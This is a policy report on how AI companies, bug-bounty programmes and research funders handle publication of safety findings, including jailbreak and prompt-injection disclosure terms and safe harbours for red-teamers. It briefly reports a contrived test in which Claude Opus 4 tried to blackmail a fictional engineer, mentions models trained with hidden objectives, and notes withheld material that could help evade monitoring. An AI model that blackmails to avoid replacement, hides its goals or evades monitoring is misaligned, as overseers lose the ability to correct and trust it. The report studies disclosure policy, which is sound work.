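If a company has published nothing on a topic, it may have done no work on it or may have kept the work private. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, sorted by research approach. To try to account for unpublished work, it also considers how much incentive the companies had to pursue each approach, whether or not they published on it. A company might well be working privately on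 an approach that would make its products more useful or satisfy regulators, for instance.

They identified three approaches with few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives. One was studying "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to examine the problem. The others were safety when many AI systems interact, and designing systems to be safe from the start. They suggested that these approaches might progress slowly without support from governments, philanthropists or academics.

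The forecast about model organisms was too pessimistic. In March 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and then asked teams of researchers to discover it. The company has since used such work in its 2026 risk report, which cites experience with deliberately adversarial training as evidence that severe hidden misalignment is somewhat unlikely. A duty or promise to publish risk assessments can thus create a new incentive for this kind of research. An analysis of incentives can only offer informed judgements about what companies will want, and it cannot show what they have kept private.

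### Reasons to publish, and ordinary reasons not to

Publishing safety research can also benefit a company commercially. It helps with recruitment, because researchers want their names on papers, and Apple had trouble hiring them when it kept its research secret. A company that publishes a safety method may persuade business customers that its products are reliable, and other laboratories will test the method for free. Publication can also influence regulation. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities. Other developers adopted similar frameworks, and California now requires large developers to publish one.

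These incentives are stronger for some kinds of safety than for others. A bank has good reason to pay for a model that won't leak its customers' data. It has much less reason to pay extra for a slightly lower risk of global catastrophe, since nearly all the benefit would go to other people. Commercial pressure therefore favours publishing on everyday reliability over rarer and more serious dangers.

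A company that publishes a bad result before its competitors also risks looking worse than they do, which gives it a reason to withhold the result. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in a contrived test, and much of the press coverage treated this as a defect of Claude. The following month Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several developers, many of which behaved similarly.

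Much safety work probably goes unpublished for mundane reasons. Writing a paper takes weeks that a researcher could spend on the next experiment, and many internal results are too small or too specific to one company's systems to interest anyone else. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that many people there worked on safety, that most of their work went unpublished, and that the company should do more to release it. He did not describe any effort to suppress it.

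Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for advanced AI, left in October 2024. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that so many people reviewed the company's output from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on every topic he considered important. He also thought it reasonable for companies to place some limits on publication. His account is named and first-hand, but it suggests caution at a prominent company rather than any particular commercial interest.

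Most of the safety and security research that AI companies leave unpublished probably has a benign explanation, such as lack of time. Academics leave many results unpublished even when no company is involved, and there is no reason to expect busier people in industry to publish more. But if a company fails to write up a hundred minor results and blocks one paper on a serious flaw, the blocked paper could matter more than all the rest. Lack of time is also partly a commercial decision, since managers decide whether staff spend a month on a paper or on the next product.

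### Sharing in private through the Frontier Model Forum

A company that does not want to publish a flaw can still tell its competitors about it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum prioritised risks to public safety and security, including biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

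Sharing warnings within the Forum could remove one commercial obstacle, because a developer can tell other members about an attack without bad publicity. Members can then fix the weakness before criminals read about it. The arrangement resembles coordinated disclosure, but the announcement doesn't commit members to publish afterwards. Universities, small companies that build on the models, and developers outside the Forum, such as DeepSeek, may never receive the warning.

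The announced categories cover dangers more than ways to address them. For example, a new method for training a model to be honest does not clearly fit any of them, although members may discuss such methods informally. The Forum has not published the full agreement, so outsiders cannot check what members must share, how quickly they must share it, or what happens if a member withholds a finding.

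### Can commercial motives be separated from fear of misuse?

Asking what an attacker would gain from the withheld information can sometimes distinguish these motives. If an attacker would gain nothing, fear of misuse cannot explain the decision to withhold it.

| What the company withheld | Evidence of a commercial reason | What publication could give an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: results that made its own models look weak | Unnamed scientists, through the *Financial Times* | Usually nothing |
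| Google DeepMind: a paper on flaws in ChatGPT | One unnamed person; disputed | A working attack, until OpenAI fixed the flaws |
| OpenAI: the text watermark | A reported internal survey; the company gave other reasons | A chance to test ways of removing the watermark |
| OpenAI: the full reasoning of o1 | The company's own statement, along with other reasons | Possibly harmful text that the summary leaves out |
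| Anthropic: examples concerning its monitoring | None | Ways to evade the monitoring |
| Anthropic: evidence on how AI speeds up its research | The company's own statements | Little, though competitors could work faster |

If DeepMind blocked unfavourable comparisons between Gemini and another company's model, that would be the clearest case of holding back research for commercial reasons. Such comparisons would not normally help anyone misuse either model, so DeepMind was probably protecting its reputation. But this is one of the less well documented cases, because it depends on scientists whom the newspaper did not name and on papers that nobody outside the company has read. The best-documented commercial reasons are from OpenAI and Anthropic, but in those cases there were also safety reasons to withhold the research.

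How a company withholds information can also suggest why it does so. A company that fears misuse can publish the general finding without the working attack, set a date for releasing the rest, or show everything to people with no commercial use for it. Anthropic took the third approach when it gave METR access to the evidence it later redacted. Its refusal to give a parliamentary committee the same evidence is harder to explain by fear of misuse. If it also refuses the request for a confidential copy, commercial caution will be the more likely explanation.

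Even the people who make these decisions may not be able to separate their motives. A review that includes lawyers, product managers and security staff can reject a paper for several reasons at once, and the author may be told only the most respectable one. An independent reviewer who reads the withheld material can at least judge whether it changes the conclusions, as METR did, and could also judge whether each passage would help an attacker, a competitor or neither.

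## What may outside researchers publish about flaws they find in AI systems?

Anyone who tests a commercial AI model through an account has agreed to the developer's terms of service. Researchers who want payment for reporting a flaw, or special access to a model, accept further conditions, which often determine whether and when they can publish. If a researcher has already agreed not to publish, the company has little need for a court order like the Megamos injunction.

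### What terms of service forbid

Terms of service mostly restrict testing rather than publication. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) compared the policies of seven developers and found that the terms of popular systems banned many ordinary safety tests, including jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules. A developer can close the account of anyone who breaks the terms, and may be able to sue. US computer-misuse law allows lawsuits over unauthorised access, and copyright law allows them over bypassing technical protections.

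Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended, but they withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' identities. In the one case they describe, Midjourney gave no warning or reason when it repeatedly suspended an artist who had reported that its image generator plagiarised images. A suspension is less frightening than a lawsuit, but it can halt a researcher's other projects on the same model.

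The paper adds that some researchers told only close contacts what they had found, or tested milder attacks than the ones they thought important. It bases this on informal conversations among its authors and their colleagues, so the evidence doesn't show how common the problem is. The evidence also misses anyone who was too worried to start such research.

Some companies run access programmes for researchers they have approved. These reduce the risk of suspension, but the companies choose who gets in, and Longpre and colleagues found that they often didn't notify rejected applicants. OpenAI also commissions tests from a network of outside specialists. It vets the members and decides who gets each job, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Testers who want more work therefore have a reason to be tactful about the flaws they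 find, even if their contract allows them to speak freely.

### Bounty rules at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI run open programmes for security flaws in their software and private programmes, with stricter secrecy rules, for jailbreaks.

Under Anthropic's security policy of May 2026, researchers must not reveal even the existence of a flaw until the company gives written permission, and the policy sets no deadline for doing so. Anthropic's jailbreak programme pays up to $35,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, a technique that works across a wide range of prompts, if it extracts detailed answers about biological threats. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to disclose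 anything else, including jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed.

A 2024 version of OpenAI's security bounty rules requires researchers to keep a flaw confidential until the company authorises its release. OpenAI aims to do so within 90 days, but researchers gain no right to publish if it misses that target. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a second public bounty for safety problems, such as prompt injections that hijack a user's AI agent at least half the time, but it left jailbreaks to private programmes. The non-disclosure agreement in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covers prompts, the model's responses, findings and all communications. In July OpenAI (2026) made the bio bounty a permanent private programme and raised the top reward to $50,000.

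Google, by contrast, asks for reasonable notice before publication but says it doesn't try to control which flaws researchers disclose or how. Brown and Jaycox (2024) wrote in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, "We buy bugs, not silence." Under an early-2025 version of Google's general bounty rules, researchers who publish too early usually lose the reward. When Brown and Jaycox's post appeared, the AI bounty didn't cover jailbreaks, so the promise not to control disclosure was easier to make than it would have been for a programme about biological weapons.

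| Programme | What researchers must keep secret | What ends the secrecy | Protection from legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security flaws (2026) | The flaw and its existence | Anthropic's written confirmation; no time limit | Anthropic won't sue if it alone decides that the researcher acted in good faith |
| Anthropic, jailbreaks | Nearly everything, including fixed jailbreaks | Anthropic's consent; no time limit | None stated in the programme's public terms |
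| OpenAI, security flaws (2024 version) | Details of the flaw | OpenAI's authorisation, with a 90-day target | A promise not to sue, which also covers research on models |
| OpenAI, biological-risk jailbreaks (2026) | Prompts, responses, findings and communications | Terms of the non-disclosure agreement | None stated in the July announcement |
| Google, general bounty (2024–25) | The flaw, for a reasonable period | Reasonable notice; no approval needed | None stated in the general rules |

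Anthropic and OpenAI run their security bounties through platforms with their own rules. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, a fixed flaw is published within 30 days by default if neither side objects. A company can instead require its approval for each release. If it then ignores a request for 180 days despite regular reminders, the researcher may publish, unless the company's own policy forbids it. A company that refuses the request can block publication indefinitely. Anthropic uses HackerOne but also requires researchers to get its written confirmation, so the 180-day exception may not help them.

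OpenAI runs its bug bounty on Bugcrowd, whose *Standard Disclosure Terms* can restrict the publication of even those reports that OpenAI rejects. The terms apply to duplicates and to flaws outside a programme's scope, so a researcher who submits a jailbreak to the wrong programme could earn nothing and still need permission to publish it. Bugcrowd advises researchers who want to keep their right to publish such flaws to report them directly to the company concerned.

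### Ninety days or no limit

A 90-day disclosure limit starts when researchers report a flaw to the company, so it does not cover any delay before the report. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) write that they found a flaw in ChatGPT on 11 July, told OpenAI on 30 August and allowed 90 days for a fix before publishing. That period ended on 28 November, 140 days after the discovery, because 50 days had passed before they told OpenAI.

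In early August, several other people had independently noticed the same odd behaviour but didn't realise that the text came from training data. One of them could have worked this out and published it before OpenAI knew about the flaw. The longer a flaw stays secret, the more likely someone less careful is to find it.

If the company has done nothing by day 90, a fixed deadline lets users learn about the danger, whereas an open-ended duty of silence lets the company leave the flaw unfixed while the researcher can't warn anyone. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, made this objection to OpenAI's first bounty rules in 2023. Culafi reported that Moussouris thought the public should know about problems OpenAI chose not to fix, and that she said the best researchers refuse to sign non-disclosure agreements without guaranteed pay.

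Ninety days is somewhat longer than the 30 to 60 days that NIH considers reasonable for a sponsor to review a university paper. Many sponsors have asked for more than six months, but a review period normally ends on a known date. The jailbreak bounties are more like contracts that forbid publication without the sponsor's consent, which most US universities in the 2001 survey refused to sign. Unlike universities, which can negotiate with sponsors, bounty hunters usually have to accept standard terms. But they give up only the right to discuss one programme, whereas a sponsor's contract can cover years of someone's work.

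### What a released report contains

The public may learn little about a flaw even when a report on it is released. *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT* (Uzonyi, 2026), which appeared on Bugcrowd, describes an ordinary session in which ChatGPT produced what looked like someone else's medical information. A reviewer first closed the report as not reproducible. OpenAI later confirmed an underlying fault that "occurred only in narrow conditions", fixed it and paid $2,000. The report has Bugcrowd's top priority rating.

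The page gives the rating, the reward and a history of the report. It omits the prompts and the steps for reproducing the fault, and OpenAI never told Uzonyi the cause. According to the page, Uzonyi believes that the records were real, but OpenAI did not confirm that they belonged to another user. Readers therefore learn that something serious may have happened but can't check it.

According to a notice left in the text from an earlier draft, OpenAI had authorised only a statement that Uzonyi had submitted a report and received an award. Bugcrowd's rules require both sides to agree to a release, so OpenAI presumably approved the fuller version later. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that OpenAI rewarded reports of 409 security flaws between April 2023 and March 2026, so one released report is weak evidence of how it treats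 the others.

The security company Tenable (2026) published an account of a flaw in an Anthropic tool that runs Claude on the coding site GitHub. It explains how the attack worked, which version of the tool fixed it, and when each exchange about the flaw took place. Tenable reported the flaw on 12 February. The next day the automated system of HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, dismissed it as a configuration issue, Tenable objected, and Anthropic reopened the report. These details let other researchers judge both the flaw and Anthropic's response.

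### The companies' case for confidentiality

The usual reason for coordinated disclosure, as given in Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, is to prevent harm to the company's services, its customers and others. Jailbreaks are harder to deal with than ordinary software flaws because, as Brown and Jaycox point out, a model may have infinitely many and eliminating them all may be impossible. A jailbreak could therefore still work after 90 days or a year.

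The potential harm of publishing also matters. In a 2018 Axios article, *Computer science's public safety question*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre suggested withholding a harmful finding if it was hard to discover but easy to reproduce. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons fits that description, because an expert may need weeks to find one that others may then be able to use just by copying a piece of text. Publishing details of the filters, or the questions Anthropic uses to test them, could also help an attacker.

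Users also have less need for a warning when the flawed model runs on the company's own computers. People who had installed Anthropic's GitHub tool needed to know about the flaw so they could update the tool, but OpenAI can repair ChatGPT for everyone at once. Users might still want to know, for instance to decide whether to trust ChatGPT with medical records.

These arguments are much stronger for keeping a working jailbreak secret than for keeping everything secret. Even a fixed jailbreak could inspire a new one or work on another company's model. But an attacker would gain little from learning that testers had beaten a filter three times in a month, and Anthropic's terms forbid participants from revealing that too. Anthropic keeps the right to publish whatever they submit. The public therefore learns how well the filters performed in the programme only if Anthropic releases the results.

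Anthropic applies a different rule to other people's software. It uses its models to search open-source programs for flaws, reports them privately, and publishes the details after a disclosure period. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12%. It therefore accepts that a deadline can be reasonable even when many flaws remain unfixed, though software flaws are easier to fix than jailbreaks. OpenAI is more consistent. Under its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, it keeps flaws private by default and usually waits for the other company's consent before publishing, much as it expects researchers to wait for OpenAI's.

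### Safe harbours and shared reporting

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises to researchers who follow reasonable disclosure rules. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue them for good-faith research, even when a test breaks the terms of service. The company would not be the only judge of good faith. Researchers would keep dangerous details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days, after which the company could no longer demand silence.

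The second is a technical safe harbour, which protects researchers' accounts from suspension. Without it, a company could keep its promise not to sue and still end a project by closing the researcher's account. To reduce the risk of malicious users posing as researchers, universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance, though this could exclude people without the right connections. Anyone suspended by mistake could appeal.

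The evidence for the proposal is strongest on what company policies allowed, since anyone could read them, and weaker on how much research they prevented. Even so, an honest company would give up little by making the promises, because they wouldn't protect anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules.

A follow-up proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), deals with what happens after someone finds a flaw. According to the Knight Institute's *Responsible AI Regulation Supporting Independent Researchers*, it calls for stronger protections, a new standard for reporting flaws and infrastructure to coordinate the reports. The argument relies largely on experience in computer security, where such reporting systems already exist. Cohen and Sherrets, who work for HackerOne, a company that sells these services, also think AI developers could adapt the systems (*HackerOne Joins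 Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*).

Current rules show why a shared channel could help. Anthropic's disclosure policy asks anyone who finds a flaw affecting several AI services to report it separately to each company. Anthropic's security bounty explicitly allows this, but its jailbreak programme forbids participants from disclosing a jailbreak outside the programme without consent. Read literally, that rule could stop a participant from warning OpenAI that the same technique works on ChatGPT.

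### Who has acted on the proposals?

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model flaws and to academic safety research after seeing an early draft of Longpre and colleagues' 2024 paper, although they thought the scope was still unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that more than 350 people signed an open letter supporting safe harbours, and that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection. Anthropic's 2026 security policy still leaves it to the company to judge whether researchers acted in good faith, which was one of the main complaints in the 2024 paper.

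In January 2026 HackerOne launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Customers that adopt it promise not to take legal action, to waive some of their terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party sues them over authorised work. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* cites both proposals and says a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith. The launch announcement named no company that had adopted the standard and made no specific promise about suspended accounts.

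Companies may be slow to adopt HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research. Its older safe harbour, for ordinary security research, dates from 2022. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), published by the makers of a security-testing tool, found the older version in 171 of the 590 programmes visible to one researcher's account (29%). HackerOne now turns on the older version by default for new programmes, but companies must opt in to the AI version.

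The United States has done less than Europe to protect outside researchers. In 2022 the US Justice Department said prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that this doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for research on generative AI, reasoning that the main obstacle was companies' control of their platforms rather than copyright law. This suggests that the technical safe harbour matters more than the legal one.

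The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to what Longpre and colleagues wanted. Companies that sign it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators who publish findings about their most capable models, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. The companies may delay publication by up to 30 business days, or longer if earlier release would materially increase the risk. The code is voluntary, and it is unclear whether someone who joins a private jailbreak bounty counts as an independent evaluator.

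### Firms that sell AI testing

A company that tests other companies' AI systems can treat its collection of attacks as a product. Each working attack helps it find flaws for paying clients, and loses much of its value once developers read it and train their models to resist it. But publicity about an attack can help sell protection, as in the smart card case, so a firm may publish a few striking examples and keep the rest secret.

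Clients often require researchers to keep their findings confidential. Bugcrowd, by default, bars anyone from ever publishing the results of some of its paid testing services. HackerOne's private programmes are also confidential by default, and HackerOne advises researchers in its standards not to join them if they intend to publish anything. In these arrangements, the client decides whether to allow publication, even if the testing firm would like the publicity.

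Testing firms release anything from full technical accounts to bare totals. Tenable explained its attack on Anthropic's tool in detail, and Robust Intelligence helped write a public paper on automated jailbreaks. The makers of pwnkit published only summary figures from their audit and kept the underlying data as "private competitive intel". That data described companies' bounty policies, not flaws, so fear of misuse is an unlikely reason for withholding it.

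## What do funders of AI safety research require about patents and publication?

Funders of AI safety research can require grantees to publish their work, but they differ widely in whether they do. The UK government's model contract for alignment research does not require grantees to publish anything, whereas Google's charitable arm requires some grantees to put their code under an open licence within three months.

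### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with a coalition of funders. The project pays for research on making AI systems behave as people intend and on preventing harm if they don't. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

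The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's model contract, the *Grant Funding Agreement*, applies only to projects that DSIT itself pays for. Other members of the coalition may use contracts with different terms.

Under DSIT's contract, the grantee owns everything it produces, including any patents. The government receives a permanent, worldwide licence to use the results without paying, and can let others do the same. The contract defines "use" to include publishing the material and selling products based on it, but only "for the purpose of supporting other projects". If a university used this money to develop and patent the filter from the earlier hypothetical, the government could let another research group use it. It is less clear whether the government could let a company build the filter into a commercial chatbot.

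No clause in the contract requires the grantee to publish, sets a deadline for publishing, or gives the government a right to review papers. Research grantees may spend the money on publishing their results, and they must acknowledge the government's support when they present the work in public.

The confidentiality clause could still delay some papers. It forbids grantees from disclosing the government's confidential information without written consent, and sets no time limit. Confidential information includes anything "developed by the Parties in the course of delivering the Funded Activities". Grantees own their results, so the clause should not stop them from publishing work they did alone. But AISI also offers projects support from its own researchers, and the government might partly own results developed jointly.

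Asked whether publications would need approval, AISI replied in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it would decide any restrictions case by case, depending on the funder and the type of project. It also said that the funding agreement was typically not negotiable. A researcher could therefore apply without knowing what restrictions to expect, and later have little room to negotiate them. The answer dates from August 2025, before any awards, so restrictions may have turned out to be rare.

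AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria that applicants had to pass. One was whether the research was "actionable", which included how the findings would be "disseminated, shared with key stakeholders, and/or applied in practice". This gave sharing more weight than NIH's 2003 data rule did, since NIH's reviewers did not score the sharing plan. But the wording would allow a plan to brief a few AI companies and publish nothing.

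An individual grant can set further requirements, because the contract has space for performance measures agreed with each grantee. AISI accepts papers and code as deliverables and pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee reports on its milestones. It could therefore make publication a milestone and withhold payment until the paper is published. But if the milestone is only to deliver a paper to AISI, the grantee can meet it without making the paper public.

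### Companies as grantees and as funders

Companies could also apply to the Alignment Project, but on additional terms that depended on the funder. DSIT's grants are for non-commercial research, and a business that had received more than £315,000 of certain public support in three years might be ineligible. The coalition also offered companies venture capital, which private funders invest in return for a share of the company.

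AISI warned that projects with venture capital might face "additional considerations around commercial or sensitive information". Investors profit only if the company becomes more valuable, which may depend on keeping competitors from using its method. They might be satisfied with a patent, which allows publication after filing, or they might prefer a trade secret. Venture capital could still be good for safety if it turned a technique into a product that developers installed, but other researchers could not check how well the technique worked if it were secret.

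The coalition's funders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, alongside governments and charities. Each funder could score applications by its own criteria, so a developer might prefer research that improves its products to research that exposes their flaws. A developer might also ask to see papers before publication, as many companies that sponsor academic life scientists have done. DSIT's model contract gives the companies no right to review papers from the projects DSIT pays for. The companies' influence on the choice of topics would be harder to detect than a delayed paper, because nobody outside the coalition can compare the funded projects with the ones each company rejected.

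### AISI's other grants

The institute's first grant programme had stricter publication rules. It awarded grants of up to £200,000 to 20 projects on systemic safety, which means protecting society and its infrastructure from the effects of AI rather than making the models safer. According to AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, the grantees owned their results but had to make "every reasonable effort" to share the knowledge with the public. They also had to release any software under an open-source licence. The funder could agree to exceptions in writing.

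The difference between the two programmes may be due to the contracts AISI used rather than a change in its views on openness. It ran the systemic safety grants with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, which has long experience of paying universities. DSIT's contract looks like a general government form adapted for research. It has detailed rules on lobbying and logos but mentions publishing research only as something the grant may pay for.

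UKRI's standard terms, which also applied to the systemic safety grants, require researchers to publish their results "in accordance with normal academic practice" and to share their data. Both duties are subject to the university's own procedures, so its technology transfer office could still delay a paper while preparing a patent application. The terms set no limit on that delay.

UKRI can suspend or reclaim a grant for any breach, but its fixed penalties are for late paperwork. If UKRI has not received the financial statement, or a final report where it requires one, within three months of the end of the grant, it recovers 20% of what the grantee spent. After six months, it recovers all of it. UKRI has no fixed penalty for a late paper or dataset, although that delay may affect other researchers much more.

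AISI's Challenge Fund is the most likely of the three programmes to produce security findings, because its topics include cyberattacks and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. AISI's *Grants* describes awards of £50,000 to £200,000 for universities and non-profits, again paid in arrears against milestones. A July 2025 notice on the government's procurement website (Contracts Finder, 2025) lists the fund's contract terms among the documents available to applicants.

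### Google.org's three-month rule

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, has run a call for proposals with partners including Google's charitable arm Google.org, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA also runs a programme called Safeguarded AI.

Recipients of Google.org's share of the money in this call must license code and other inventions under Apache 2.0 within three months of creating them, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google Funding Conditions*. Applicants who refuse can still receive money from the other three funders, though those funders may have had rules of their own.

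The three-month deadline runs from the creation of the code, so postponing the paper doesn't extend it. It also leaves time to file for a patent, which took two weeks in the earlier example. But a patent would be worth less to a university, because the Apache licence lets people use the patents behind the released code, as it does with OpenAI's Privacy Filter.

The rule has gaps. Code can carry an open licence while sitting on a private computer, so the rule should also require researchers to post it publicly. A program that changes every day has no obvious date of creation. More importantly for safety, the rule covers code and inventions but not flaws in a model, so a researcher could release a filter on time without publishing the measurements showing how often attacks get past it.

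### AI Forge

In the United States, the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation have developed a programme called AI Forge, which funds university research on how models work internally, how to keep them under control and how to make them harder to attack. DARPA's *AI Forge* describes a forum in which universities, leading AI companies and government agencies choose and manage the projects together.

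In June 2026, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) asked universities about their capabilities and said that forum participants would share the intellectual property from funded projects. It told universities "unable or unwilling to agree to a shared IP framework" not to respond. Nearly 130 universities responded.

AI Forge lists 129 institutions, including two connected with the 2026 patent suits, MIT and the University of Tennessee, Knoxville. So a university that enforces its old patents may still accept open terms for new work if a funder requires them. This is only early evidence, because responding did not commit a university to anything and the programme had not yet listed any active projects.

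DARPA's June notice gave the MIT License as an example of a suitable licence. The programme's later guidance encourages Apache 2.0 and requires government approval for an equivalent. The change matters because the MIT License, unlike Apache 2.0, doesn't mention patents. Applicants must also disclose any existing intellectual property that the project would build on, which can reveal in advance that the new code will depend on something other people cannot freely use.

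An open licence does not guarantee early publication. DARPA also asked universities which government contract terms usually slowed them down, and gave publication restrictions as an example. The non-profit that administers the programme negotiates a contract with each selected university, and any such restriction would appear in that contract. However, the projects must qualify as fundamental research, which US policy generally leaves researchers free to publish.

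Ordinary NSF grants fall under the Bayh-Dole Act, which lets universities keep and patent their inventions. In September 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed that the government take half of what universities earn from patents on research it funded. The change would weaken their incentive to patent but would not require anyone to publish sooner.

### How the terms compare

In the table, "not checked" means the comparison does not cover a funder's terms, though they may well be public. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large philanthropic funder of AI safety research. The AI Safety Fund is a grant programme linked to the Frontier Model Forum.

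| Funder or programme | Who owns the results | Duty to publish | Deadline | Code and data | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, paid for by DSIT | Grantee; broad licence to the government | None in the model contract | None | No duty to release | Payment in arrears; government can reclaim the grant for a serious breach |
| Alignment Project, paid for by others | Depends on the funder's contract | Decided case by case | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
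| AISI systemic safety grants | Grantee, normally | Every reasonable effort to share knowledge | None fixed | Open-source software; data under UKRI policy | UKRI can suspend or reclaim the grant |
| AISI Challenge Fund | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Payment in arrears against milestones |
| Google.org, through the Cooperative AI Foundation | Not checked | Not checked | Three months from creation, for code and inventions | Apache 2.0 for code | Not checked |
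| AI Forge | Not checked; results to be shared | Not checked | Not checked | Permissive open-source licence | Set in each university's contract |
| Schmidt Sciences, ARIA's Safeguarded AI, Coefficient Giving, AI Safety Fund | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Ordinary NSF grants | University can keep its inventions | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

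No study yet seems to have tested whether any of these terms make AI safety researchers share more. Most of the programmes are too new to study well. For example, AISI announced its first Alignment Project decisions no earlier than late 2025, and the projects could run for up to two years.

A simple first step would be to count how many of the institute's 20 systemic safety projects and 60 or so Alignment Project grants had public papers, code and data a year after they ended. If the systemic safety projects shared more, the reason might be their stricter terms or the different kinds of research the two programmes fund. A study of how hospitals use AI, for example, may produce less code than an experiment on a language model. A fairer test would randomly choose which grantees within one programme had their outputs checked before the next payment. The funder could then measure how checking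 affects what grantees share.

### Which lessons from biomedicine have funders used?

Three features of biomedical funding seem worth copying: a fixed deadline (as in the Bermuda Principles), access to inputs on terms the funder negotiates (as with DuPont's mice), and checks before further payment (as with NIH's public access rule). The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

Google.org's rule has the clearest deadline among the terms compared here. A requirement to make "every reasonable effort" is much harder to enforce, because a grantee who has published nothing after a year can always point to some effort. A deadline also helps researchers when a company asks them to wait, because they can reply that their grant doesn't allow it.

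DSIT's contract provides for monthly reviews, and AISI expects regular calls between its staff and grantees. Reviewers could check compliance by using one of these calls to ask for links to the paper, code and data. Sharing increased substantially after the Parkinson's funder ASAP carried out similar checks. AISI would have to require grantees to release their work before it could withhold money for failing to do so.

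Access to inputs is the least developed of the three. The Alignment Project offers computing power and credits for using commercial models, and AI Forge also plans to supply access to models. This solves the problem of cost, but a grantee may still be subject to terms of service that forbid the tests it wants to run, and could lose its account for running them.

NIH dealt with a similar problem by negotiating once with DuPont on behalf of the scientists it funded. AISI is in a good position to try this because OpenAI and Anthropic are members of its coalition. It could ask them to promise every grantee that they would not suspend accounts over approved tests or block publication after an agreed period. Individual researchers have little bargaining power, but a developer might find it awkward to refuse a government when the two are funding the research together. NIH's agreements are the strongest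 evidence that a funder can increase research in this way, so negotiating for grantees may be more useful than adding another rule about data.

### An exception for flaws that nobody has fixed

Requiring immediate release suited the human genome because a DNA sequence didn't give anyone a ready-made way to attack a computer system, as a working jailbreak or prompt injection does. If a grantee had to post one of these attacks within a day, attackers could use it before the developer had time to respond. Even Google.org's three-month rule could cause trouble, since the code it covers would include programs that carry out attacks.

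An exception to sharing for results that could help attackers needs limits, or it could become an excuse for indefinite secrecy. Almost any safety result might help an attacker, and developers have a commercial reason to say that they need more time to fix a flaw. UKRI's terms for the systemic safety grants allowed written exceptions to the duty to share but did not say how long an exception could last.

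A better clause would cover only the details that someone needs to reproduce an attack on a system in use. Researchers would have to report the flaw to the affected developers within a week of confirming it, and could then hold those details back for 90 days. The one-week limit would prevent a long wait before the 90 days began, like the one after Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the ChatGPT flaw.

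If the flaw was still dangerous after 90 days, the funder could extend the period once, by up to 90 days, and would have to record its reasons. The developer could argue for an extension but not grant one. A funder that also sells AI systems should leave the decision to someone else, such as an independent security specialist. This would matter for a coalition like the Alignment Project's, where the affected developer might be one of the funders.

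Suppose the researchers in the earlier example confirmed the flaw on 2 March 2026 and reported it on 9 March. The first period would end on 7 June, and the longest possible extension on 5 September. The researchers could publish sooner if the developer fixed the flaw. They could publish the rest of their work immediately, such as a general warning or an evaluation that did not reveal the attack. If the filter revealed how the attack worked, they could share the filter privately with other developers during the delay.

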